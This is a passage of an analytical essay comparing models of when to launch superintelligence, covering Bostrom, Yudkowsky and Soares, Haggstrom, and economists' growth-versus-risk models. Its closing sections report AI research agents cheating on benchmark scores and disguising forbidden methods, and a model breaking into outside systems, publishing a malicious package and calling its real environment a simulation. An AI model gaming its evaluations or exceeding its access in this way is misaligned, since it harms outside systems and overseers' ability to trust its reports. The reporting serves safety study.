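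In another supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they explain what the time is for. They think humans are nowhere near solving the alignment problem (the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for us), though they don't think it is unsolvable. They also think humans are bad at telling whether they have solved it, and compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Ordinary science can survive such mistakes because a failed theory doesn't usually kill everyone. In their view, handing the work to AI doesn't help, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

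Yudkowsky and Soares's favoured plan is to enhance human intelligence until some researchers are a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann and can recognise their own errors. Even these researchers might need years or decades. They admit that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend pursuing several others alongside it. But they insist that it can't succeed in a race against AI companies, and that the companies therefore have to stop first.

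They dispute the timing models' assumptions about launch risk and safety progress. They put the risk of launching today close to 100% and expect the rate of safety progress to be close to zero with present methods. They also reject the smooth risk curve, expecting the risk to stay very high for decades and then fall a long way, if it falls at all. Rules that compare the next year's gain with the next year's loss fail on such a curve, because each single year of waiting looks useless. Binder notes in a footnote that a longer wait can be worthwhile even when a short one isn't.

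Their inputs lead to a long wait even on the person-affecting view. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today carries a 99% risk, that nothing improves for 50 years, and that the risk then drops to 5%. A person alive today has a 27% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 1% if the launch is now. Waiting gives an expected 410 life-years, launching now gives 14, and never launching gives 40. At these risk levels, even a 180-year wait would be better than launching now. If the risk today were only 50%, the longest worthwhile wait would be about 26 years.

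Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about AI, not ethics. He claims that launching reasonably soon raises our life expectancy even on highly pessimistic assumptions about misaligned AI. This holds at a risk of 90%, and also at 99% if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, because waiting 16 years is then enough. But at 99% with no safety progress, the entry in his grid is "never". Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares about both the risk and the rate of safety progress can therefore derive a ban from his model without giving any weight to future generations.

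They draft the ban as a treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its first article forbids member states to develop superintelligence by any means. Another bans training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and member states must keep larger clusters of AI chips in facilities that an international agency monitors. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that strict enforcement is essential because a few governments might be reckless enough to build superintelligence anyway. The draft allows states, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware by military force, even in countries that never joined.

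Although the preamble's reference to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions" and the review conference every three years suggest a delay, the treaty has no end date, and changing the purpose of an article requires the agreement of every member state. The agency could relax its technical limits by majority vote, but a single government could keep the ban on superintelligence in place after the launch risk had fallen below everyone's threshold. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. If the aim is to delay superintelligence only until the risk is low enough, the draft needs a better way of deciding when that has happened.

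Enforcement could also change the hazards of waiting. If the threat of strikes between nuclear powers raised the background extinction rate from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, humanity's best wait in the worked example would fall from 38 years to 23. The draft also lets the agency exempt medical technology from the training limits. This could lengthen the best wait for existing people, because narrow medical AI that reduced ordinary mortality would make a delay less deadly. Neither effect has a reliable estimate.

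*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a fuller model agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on similar limits and on tracking AI chips. Its authors believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it and concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. A long wait is therefore an option only if governments act before AI advances too far for such an agreement to work. The timing models leave out this constraint because they assume that someone can choose the launch date freely.

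### Haggstrom's reply

Haggstrom accepts that an aligned superintelligence would very probably extend life radically. He mainly objects to what Bostrom maximises. He is startled that a founder of longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, would write a paper about existing people only. He admits that Bostrom is open about the restriction, but calls it a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer critics who call the policy reckless by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that perspective first and leaving the other for a future that may never come.

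The charge is partly unfair, since *Astronomical Waste* had already said that the person-affecting view favours speed. But Haggstrom has a point about doing the person-affecting analysis first, because Bostrom says in his forum preface that the impersonal analysis might never get done. Policymakers could easily mistake the first analysis for the complete one, and Haggstrom says the thought of them reading the paper gives him nightmares. He worries in particular about Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who he thinks is already highly motivated to press ahead.

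Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom adds up people's well-being when he should ask what they want. Many people want humanity to continue, and would accept a shorter life for its sake. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only among the living. As Haggstrom summarises the argument, that concern mostly cancels out. A mother and son each want the other to reach the age of superintelligence, so the best launch date for the two of them stays about the same. Concern for future generations doesn't cancel, because Bostrom's sum leaves those generations out. One could reply that people are confused about their preferences and would choose Bostrom's date if they thought harder. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and rejects it when pursuing longer lives means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

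His objection changes the launch date even if every hazard in Bostrom's model is right. Suppose someone cares equally about their own chance of surviving the launch and humanity's chance, and wants to maximise the average of the two. With the inputs in the table above, the best wait is 16 years, when the launch risk is 9%. If humanity's survival matters nine times as much to them as their own, the best wait is 30 years, when the launch risk is 2%.

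## The economists' case: weighing growth and health against a yearly risk of extinction

Superintelligence might also make people rich. The launch-date models count wealth only as part of the quality of life after a launch, whereas economists start from it. In the launch-date models, people choose how long to prepare for a launch that happens once, can't be undone, and gets safer as they prepare. In the economists' simplest model, people can switch AI off again, so they choose how long to run it, given that each year of running it carries the same chance of extinction.

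### How long to run AI

The economist Charles Jones set out this model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate k and humanity faces an extinction hazard of h. After T years people switch AI off, and if they are still alive they keep the level of consumption they have reached. To simplify the algebra, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. A planner then chooses T to maximise

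e^(-hT) × N × u(c0 e^(kT))/ρ.

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years of AI. N is the population, c0 is consumption today, and u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c, on a scale where death counts as zero. Dividing by the discount rate ρ adds up all future years. Since N and ρ scale the whole expression, they don't affect the best T, so the planner's choice doesn't depend on how much they care about the distant future.

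Whether another year of AI is worthwhile depends on the value of a year of life. Jones estimates this at about $250,000 for an average American, based on the $10 million at which US policymakers typically value a life. That is roughly six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% outweighs it. A 2% chance is equivalent to losing 12%, so the planner should never switch AI on.

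As people get richer, they would give up a larger multiple of their consumption for a year of life, so the same 1% risk costs more. The planner stops when the cost has caught up with the growth:

v(c) = k/h, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u'(c)).

Here u'(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, AI should run until v(c) rises from 6 to 10.

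Jones admits that the risk figures are "completely made up". He chose the growth rate, five times America's long-run average, to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

### Why the curvature of utility matters

The time it takes v(c) to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists usually describe this with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1-θ)/(1-θ),

which becomes ū + ln(c) when θ is 1. A higher θ makes the curve bend more sharply, and the constant ū makes life worth more than death. (This is a different matter from risk aversion over lifespan, which concerns extra years instead of extra consumption.) The table gives the planner's choice when the yearly risk is 1%. The row for θ = 1.5 comes from the formula, and Jones reports the others.

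| Curvature θ | Years of running AI | Consumption rises to | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, v(c), however rich people already are. Raising v(c) by 4 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it.

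With θ at 2 and consumption c measured relative to today's level, the value of a year of life is 7 - 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in return. Most of that gain comes early, so the planner soon has little reason to keep taking the risk.

The gentler curve also makes the best length of run very sensitive to the risk. With θ at 1, it is 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, less than seven years at 1.5%, and zero above 1.67%.

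Jones thinks values of θ above 1 are more plausible. At 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. But nobody has observed how people value fifty times today's consumption, so a formula that fits ordinary incomes could be badly wrong at that level. Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which extends Jones's model, reports an objection from Trammell to the fixed ceiling. Unlimited money buys a better life now than it did a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI keeps inventing new goods, the ceiling may rise, and running AI for longer would be worthwhile.

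People with different incomes should also disagree about AI, even if they agree about the danger. With θ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run AI for over 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. A planner who uses American averages therefore understates how much risk poorer people might take for growth.

### When AI also lowers mortality

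Jones's second model includes medical progress and replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when humanity adopts AI. The choice is to adopt AI permanently or never. This is close to Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison, with economic growth and future generations added.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. The next table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

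| Curvature θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra consumption can improve a year only up to a limit, while each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units".

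The figures near 27% come mostly from halving mortality. With mortality of 1% and discounting of 1%, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present life. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or 67 years. A gamble that offers 67 years in place of 50 breaks even at a 25% chance of losing everything, and growth accounts for the remaining two percentage points or so.

If AI instead cut mortality to Bostrom's 0.07% a year, the acceptable risk in Jones's model for θ = 2 and 10% growth would be about 50%. This is well below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones discounts later years. In both models, the case for taking a large risk depends on medical gains. If AI brought only wealth, most of Jones's calculations would support a limit of a few percent.

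Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, lowering the discount rate to -0.45% cuts the acceptable risk for θ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, as expected when more is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too.

This second result depends on the choice being now or never, so it need not contradict the argument for patience in *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity could adopt the same medicine forty years later at a much lower risk, later generations would lose nothing by the delay, and a planner who cared about them would wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can.

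He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, an equivalence that Bostrom's reader attacked.

### Letting the risk fall during a pause

In Jones's first model, growth stops when AI is off, so refusing AI means living at today's standard forever. Houlden first modifies this by allowing 2% growth without AI and spreading the risk over the years in which AI runs. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and θ close to 1, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. With θ at 2 and any discount rate below 7%, it falls from 4.5 years to zero. Ordinary growth gives people a richer future to lose and reduces what AI adds.

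Houlden then lets society pause before running AI. He finds that a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% could have effects on total welfare ranging from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The loss comes from waiting for faster growth. AI doesn't save anyone from an early death in this model, so delay doesn't cause deaths as it does in Bostrom's.

He also calculates the best length of pause when the yearly risk falls continuously at 10% a year. Five years would lower it from 1% to 0.6%, and thirteen years to 0.27%. In his original results, no pause seemed worthwhile when utility was sharply curved. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing is worthwhile in some of those cases.

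The correction matters. With θ at 2, AI growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 2%, the best pause in the model, as Houlden describes it, is about 14 years. AI then runs for six years, with a total extinction risk of 1.5%. Without the pause, it would run for two and a half years at a total risk of 2.4%, so pausing allows more growth and lowers the risk. Raising the discount rate to 5% shortens the best pause to two or three years.

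If safety improves during the wait, the economists' problem looks much like choosing a launch date. Delay is bad in Bostrom's model because existing people may die before the launch, and in Houlden's because the planner gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Houlden warns against taking his numbers literally, and adds that a pause would be unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invested in safety research.

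### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers a planner who can't delay AI and chooses only how much to spend on reducing its risk. He assumes that someone will build AI regardless and that humanity faces the risk once, about a decade from now.

Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. It carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that a comparable effort might be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

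A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year if the money removed the whole risk.

Jones's full model starts with a 1% extinction risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. In this baseline, which gives no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the 1% risk. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

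Jones then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it is at least 1%. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

However, the baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the spending costs about four times as much as the benefit is worth.

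The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Its formula reproduces the 15.8% figure only if it counts the safety from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from just one. Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the first dollar of spending worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend on Jones's baseline inputs is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages must also be too high.

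Jones's broader claim holds up better, provided the risk is larger than he assumed. With the correction and his other inputs, spending on safety becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%, and at 5% the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For someone who accepts the 1% figure but gives weight to one future generation, the optimal amount is about 2.7% of GDP. All these results depend on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumes without direct evidence.

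### Does faster progress raise the total risk?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner are concerned with the pace of technology as a whole. Their model has no launch and doesn't single out AI. Instead, humanity passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard of existential catastrophe. Plotting the hazard against time gives what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the hazard curve. The area under it is the cumulative hazard X, and the chance that humanity survives in the long run is

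e^(-X).

Survival is possible only if X is finite, which means the hazard must eventually fall towards zero. Halting progress at a dangerous level of technology would keep the hazard constant and so guarantee an eventual catastrophe.

Suppose humanity is 50 years away from technology that makes it safe, and faces a hazard of 0.4% a year until then. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%. If progress runs twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.1, and the chance of survival rises to 90%. The same reasoning applies if the hazard rises before it falls, because faster progress shortens the worst years as well as bringing them closer.

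In the launch-date models, people alive now have more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole. Here that is reversed, because faster progress may raise the danger in the next few years even as it improves humanity's long-run chances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

The argument works only if humanity is already heading for safety. To show why it might be, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. At first people are poor and want the consumption more. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, much as pollution does in some models of economic development. The curvature θ is again decisive, because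 humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is greater than 1.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, θ is 1.5, and the hazard is 0.1% a year today and keeps rising for about 25 more years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. This result assumes a planner who responds well to danger, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse it.

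The general result also requires progress to speed up in every area, including safety. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops from positive to zero. The example seems especially relevant to AI, where companies could speed up capabilities without speeding up safety research, and the general result does not support doing that.

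The dangers discussed so far are all state risks, and transition risk changes the conclusion further. If each advance carries a fixed risk however quickly it follows the last, doubling the pace halves the dangerous period but doubles the yearly hazard. In the example above, humanity would face a hazard of 0.8% a year for 25 years, and its chance of survival would still be 82%. If rushing also made each advance twice as risky, the hazard would be 1.6% a year and the chance of survival would fall to 67%.

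Stopping also looks much better when all the risk is transitional, since a society that makes no dangerous advances then faces no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner's safety measures can still make speed the better choice, because one measure may protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one risky laboratory is operating or ten. They stress that this doesn't apply to all safety work, since every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

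Launching superintelligence poses mostly a transition risk. In Bostrom's formula, the size of that risk depends on how much safety work is done before launch, so faster progress helps only if safety work speeds up too. If safety research and capabilities both moved twice as fast, developers could launch in half the time at the same risk, and fewer people would die waiting. If only capabilities moved faster, developers could launch sooner, but launching on any given date would be as dangerous as before.

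## How much safety does a year of waiting buy?

Every launch date calculated so far depends on today's launch risk, p0, and the rate of safety progress, g, and nobody has measured either. People who agree about ethics and mortality can still arrive at launch dates decades apart because they use different values of p0 and g in the same formula.

### How far the date moves

Each doubling of today's risk lengthens the best wait by ln(2)/r, the time safety work takes to halve the risk and so cancel the doubling. That takes one year if safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year, 6.6 years at 10%, and 69 years at 1%.

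At 1% progress, humanity's threshold is 9%, so on the impersonal view raising today's risk from 20% to 40% postpones the best launch by the full 69 years. The delay is shorter for someone who counts only their own expected years of life. Their threshold is already 69%, and a risk above that can't double without exceeding 100%. The largest increase they could face is something like 70% to 99%, which adds about 34 years.

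Very slow and very fast progress both shorten the wait, as before. The table is based on the life-expectancy model with a launch risk of 50% today.

| Risk removed per year | Best wait | Launch risk then | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% | 710 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 |
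| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |

The wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the rate of progress is about 7.5%. With these mortality figures, no constant rate of progress justifies waiting even ten years if today's risk is 50%. As the rate rises from 5% to 20%, the best launch date hardly changes, but the risk on that date falls from about one in three to one in ten, so two people could agree to launch in eight years while expecting very different risks.

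Bostrom gets similar results from a fuller version of his model, which adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch and some risk aversion. At 10% progress, the risk at the best launch date is between 18% and 22% for every starting risk in his grid from 20% to 99%. At 50% progress, it is about 4% for starting risks of 5% and above. In this model, the rate of progress determines how much risk is acceptable at launch, and the starting risk mostly affects the launch date.

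### What a wrong date costs

Expected life-years change as slowly around the best date as the chance of survival does. With a risk of 50% and progress of 10%, the best wait of 9.4 years gives 910 expected years. Launching after five years gives 875, and launching after fifteen gives 876, so either mistake costs less than 4%. (This is still about 34 years per person, nearly as long as the average person has left without superintelligence.)

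The earlier launch is the worse mistake for humanity, though, because the launch risk is 30% after five years and 10% after fifteen. Someone who has no personal reason to prefer either date, but cares even slightly whether humanity survives, should choose the later one.

The reader who found the error in Bostrom's grid coded the model from the paper's appendix to work out how much later concern for future generations could push the launch. The reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, then looked for the latest launch within that limit. With a risk of 20% today and 10% progress, the wait that maximizes people's own life expectancy is eight months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. Giving up a tenth leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. Every launch date in the grid became at least four years later, and many became 10 to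 20 years later. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every delay was at least 28 years.

The reader calls the method crude, and the sacrifice achieves nothing in the rows without safety progress. Where there is progress, the result follows from the flat top of the curve. In the example with a 50% risk, a 10% sacrifice delays the launch from 9.4 years away to nearly 20 and cuts the launch risk from 19% to 6%. Reducing the risk further requires a much larger sacrifice. Waiting until the best date for humanity, 38 years away, would reduce an existing person's life expectancy by 38%.

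The results so far assume that the inputs are right. The next table shows expected life-years for someone who chooses how long to wait without knowing today's risk, with progress at 10%.

| Wait | If today's risk is 5% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330 | 700 | 70 |
| 9.4 years | 1,095 | 910 | 724 |
| 15.5 years | 955 | 871 | 787 |

The worst mistake is to launch at once in the belief that the risk is 5% when it is 95%, which loses more than 700 of a possible 787 years. The opposite mistake, waiting 15.5 years when the risk is only 5%, loses 375 of a possible 1,330 years. Even a short delay matters in that case, because the best launch date is now and each year of waiting loses nearly 2% of the total.

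Someone who thinks the three risks equally likely should act as if the risk were 50%. Expected life-years fall in a straight line as p0 rises, so only the average of the possible values matters. Averaging across each row of the table gives the figure in its middle column. For the same reason, an estimate of p0 taken from a survey should be the mean of the answers rather than the median. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 95%, the median is 5%, which implies launching now, but the mean is 23%, which implies waiting two years.

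Finding out the true risk would help more than any fine-tuning of the launch date. A person who learned which of the three columns was correct before choosing how long to wait would expect 1,009 years on average instead of 910.

### When the risk doesn't fall smoothly

The rate of progress can't be averaged in the same way. Suppose today's risk is 50%, and safety work is equally likely to remove 1% or 50% of the risk each year. Putting the average rate of 25.5% into the formula gives a wait of 6.4 years, but the best fixed wait is about 3.5 years. If progress is fast, most of the benefit arrives within that time, and if it is slow, waiting longer achieves little. Compared with launching at once, waiting 3.5 years gains 529 expected years in the fast case and loses 33 in the slow one.

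So someone who suspects that progress is slow can still have good reason to wait and see. If one year's work revealed the true rate, the best plan would be to launch at the end of that year if progress was slow and to wait until year 3.9 if it was fast. That plan gives about 13 more expected years than a fixed wait.

A similar argument applies if progress is slow now but likely to speed up. Bostrom thinks safety work would go fastest just after a system was ready to launch. Suppose work removes only 1% of the risk a year for ten years and 50% a year after that. If the formula is applied to the first ten years alone, the best choice is to launch now, which gives 700 expected years. Waiting nearly 14 years gives 971. The delay would be worthwhile even if the faster period were more than 20 years away.

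Some of the risk might also be impossible to remove, whatever researchers do. If 10 percentage points of it are fixed, the launch risk becomes

P(t) = f + (p0 - f) e^(-rt), with f = 10%.

Repeating the earlier derivation gives a new threshold:

p* = (m0 - m1 + rf)/(m0 + r).

With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10%, the floor raises the threshold from 19% to 27% and shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 8.3. The wait is shorter because waiting can remove at most 40 percentage points of risk instead of 50. With a floor of 39% or more, it would be best to launch immediately.

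A floor is worse for those who would wait until the risk is very small. Humanity's best wait shortens only from 38 years to 37, but the launch risk at the end of it is 11% instead of 1%. By then, another year of research lowers the risk so little that even a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year outweighs the gain. The only ways to do better are to find a different technique that lowers the floor or to make the world safer in the meantime.

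Delay could also raise the risk. One danger Bostrom lists is that computing power builds up and algorithms improve while AI development stands still. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once, and AI might advance more explosively than it would have at a steady pace. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control who builds it.

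The model can include this by letting accumulated computing power add back some of the risk that safety work removes. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year and better hardware raises what is left by 5%, the risk falls by 5.5% a year. The best wait is still about nine years, but the risk at launch is then 30% instead of 19%. If hardware adds back more than about 8.5% a year, launching now is better than any delay.

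If the danger comes as a single jump in launch risk when the pause ends, the jump has to be large to make the pause a mistake. Without the jump, the launch risk after 9.4 years would be 19%. The jump would have to double that to 38% for a person alive today to do as well by launching at once.

The size of the effect depends on what the pause stops. It is a strong objection to a pause that halts only the training of new models, but a weaker one to the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would cover AI systems, computing infrastructure and research on algorithms. One reader of Bostrom's post argued that a successful pause would prevent further progress in both infrastructure and algorithms. It is unclear whether governments could enforce such a pause for decades.

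### What experts' estimates can tell us about p0

The estimates already mentioned range from the median AI researcher's 5% or 10%, depending on the survey question, to nearly 100% for Yudkowsky and Soares. One commenter on Bostrom's post said that any estimate below 15% was clearly bad thinking, and put their own far above 50%.

At 10% progress, a person who counts only expected life-years would launch immediately if the risk is 5% or 10%, and would wait 16 years if it is 99%. On the impersonal view, the best wait is 16 years at 5% risk and 22 years at 10%. Changing the wording of a survey question is therefore enough to move the best launch date on this view by more than six years.

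A more basic problem is that p0 is the risk of launching today, while survey respondents are estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction whenever people actually build it. A respondent who says 5% has already allowed for the safety work they expect before then, and for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence at all.

The risk a respondent gives in a survey can be much lower than the risk of launching today. Suppose a respondent is sure that the launch will come in ten years and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. An answer of 5% then implies a risk today of 14%. If the launch is 20 years away, the same answer implies 41%, and the best wait for someone alive today rises from zero to seven and a half years. Someone who put the survey figure straight into the formula would count the benefit of future safety work and then recommend launching before that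 work was done.

Repeating the survey every year wouldn't measure the rate of progress either. If the median fell from 10% to 9%, safety research might have removed a tenth of the risk, or respondents might now expect slower AI development, stricter laws or a later launch.

### Automated safety research

The best recent evidence that safety research might speed up comes from experiments in which AI systems do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

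Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents then shared their findings and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the program disqualified any method that significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

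For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

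The contest favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could search for promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people could then refine those methods.

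In a test closer to real development, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Two other projects offer similar evidence. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. At least part of the research in all three projects took place in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, so confirmation from elsewhere would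 be useful.

Such results don't establish a value for g. If safety work removed 85% of the launch risk each year, the best wait from a risk of 50% would be only about two years, but the 85% is a share of a benchmark gap, and nobody knows how much the risk of extinction falls when a model's score on deception rises. The trained models had only a few billion parameters, and the method targeted known faults that were already easy to measure. A superintelligence might pass all these tests and still have a dangerous goal that no benchmark covers.

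The choice of problems also favoured fast progress. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because benchmarks existed, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Each experiment took about half an hour, but they point out that the most serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Testing a fix for those failures would take many long runs, so they fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The paper's title is suitably careful, but a version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

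Cheating also makes the agents' own scores less reliable as evidence of progress. A monitor caught it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to get a luckier score, but some had trained on data that imitated the benchmarks or had disguised a forbidden method. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. If agents did try hard, the measured risk could fall year after year while the actual risk stayed the same.

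The experiments do support a wider range for g. They make it more plausible that far more safety research could get done in a year of waiting than in a year now, at least on problems with a clear score. As the earlier calculation showed, an even chance of fast or slow progress can justify waiting several years.

### Are newer models safer?

Another approach is to check whether AI models behave better from one generation to the next. Anthropic made this comparison after discovering that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its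 surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A separate test measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of any Anthropic model released since the Claude 4 series. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain some of the improvement, since more alignment training reduced the bias in its experiments.

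This is encouraging evidence, and it comes from frontier models rather than small ones. But a fall from 80% to 30% doesn't mean that one generation of work removed over 60% of the danger. Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly on these tests, and Anthropic designed the main test around Mythos 5's worst known failure, so almost any other model would look better by comparison. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

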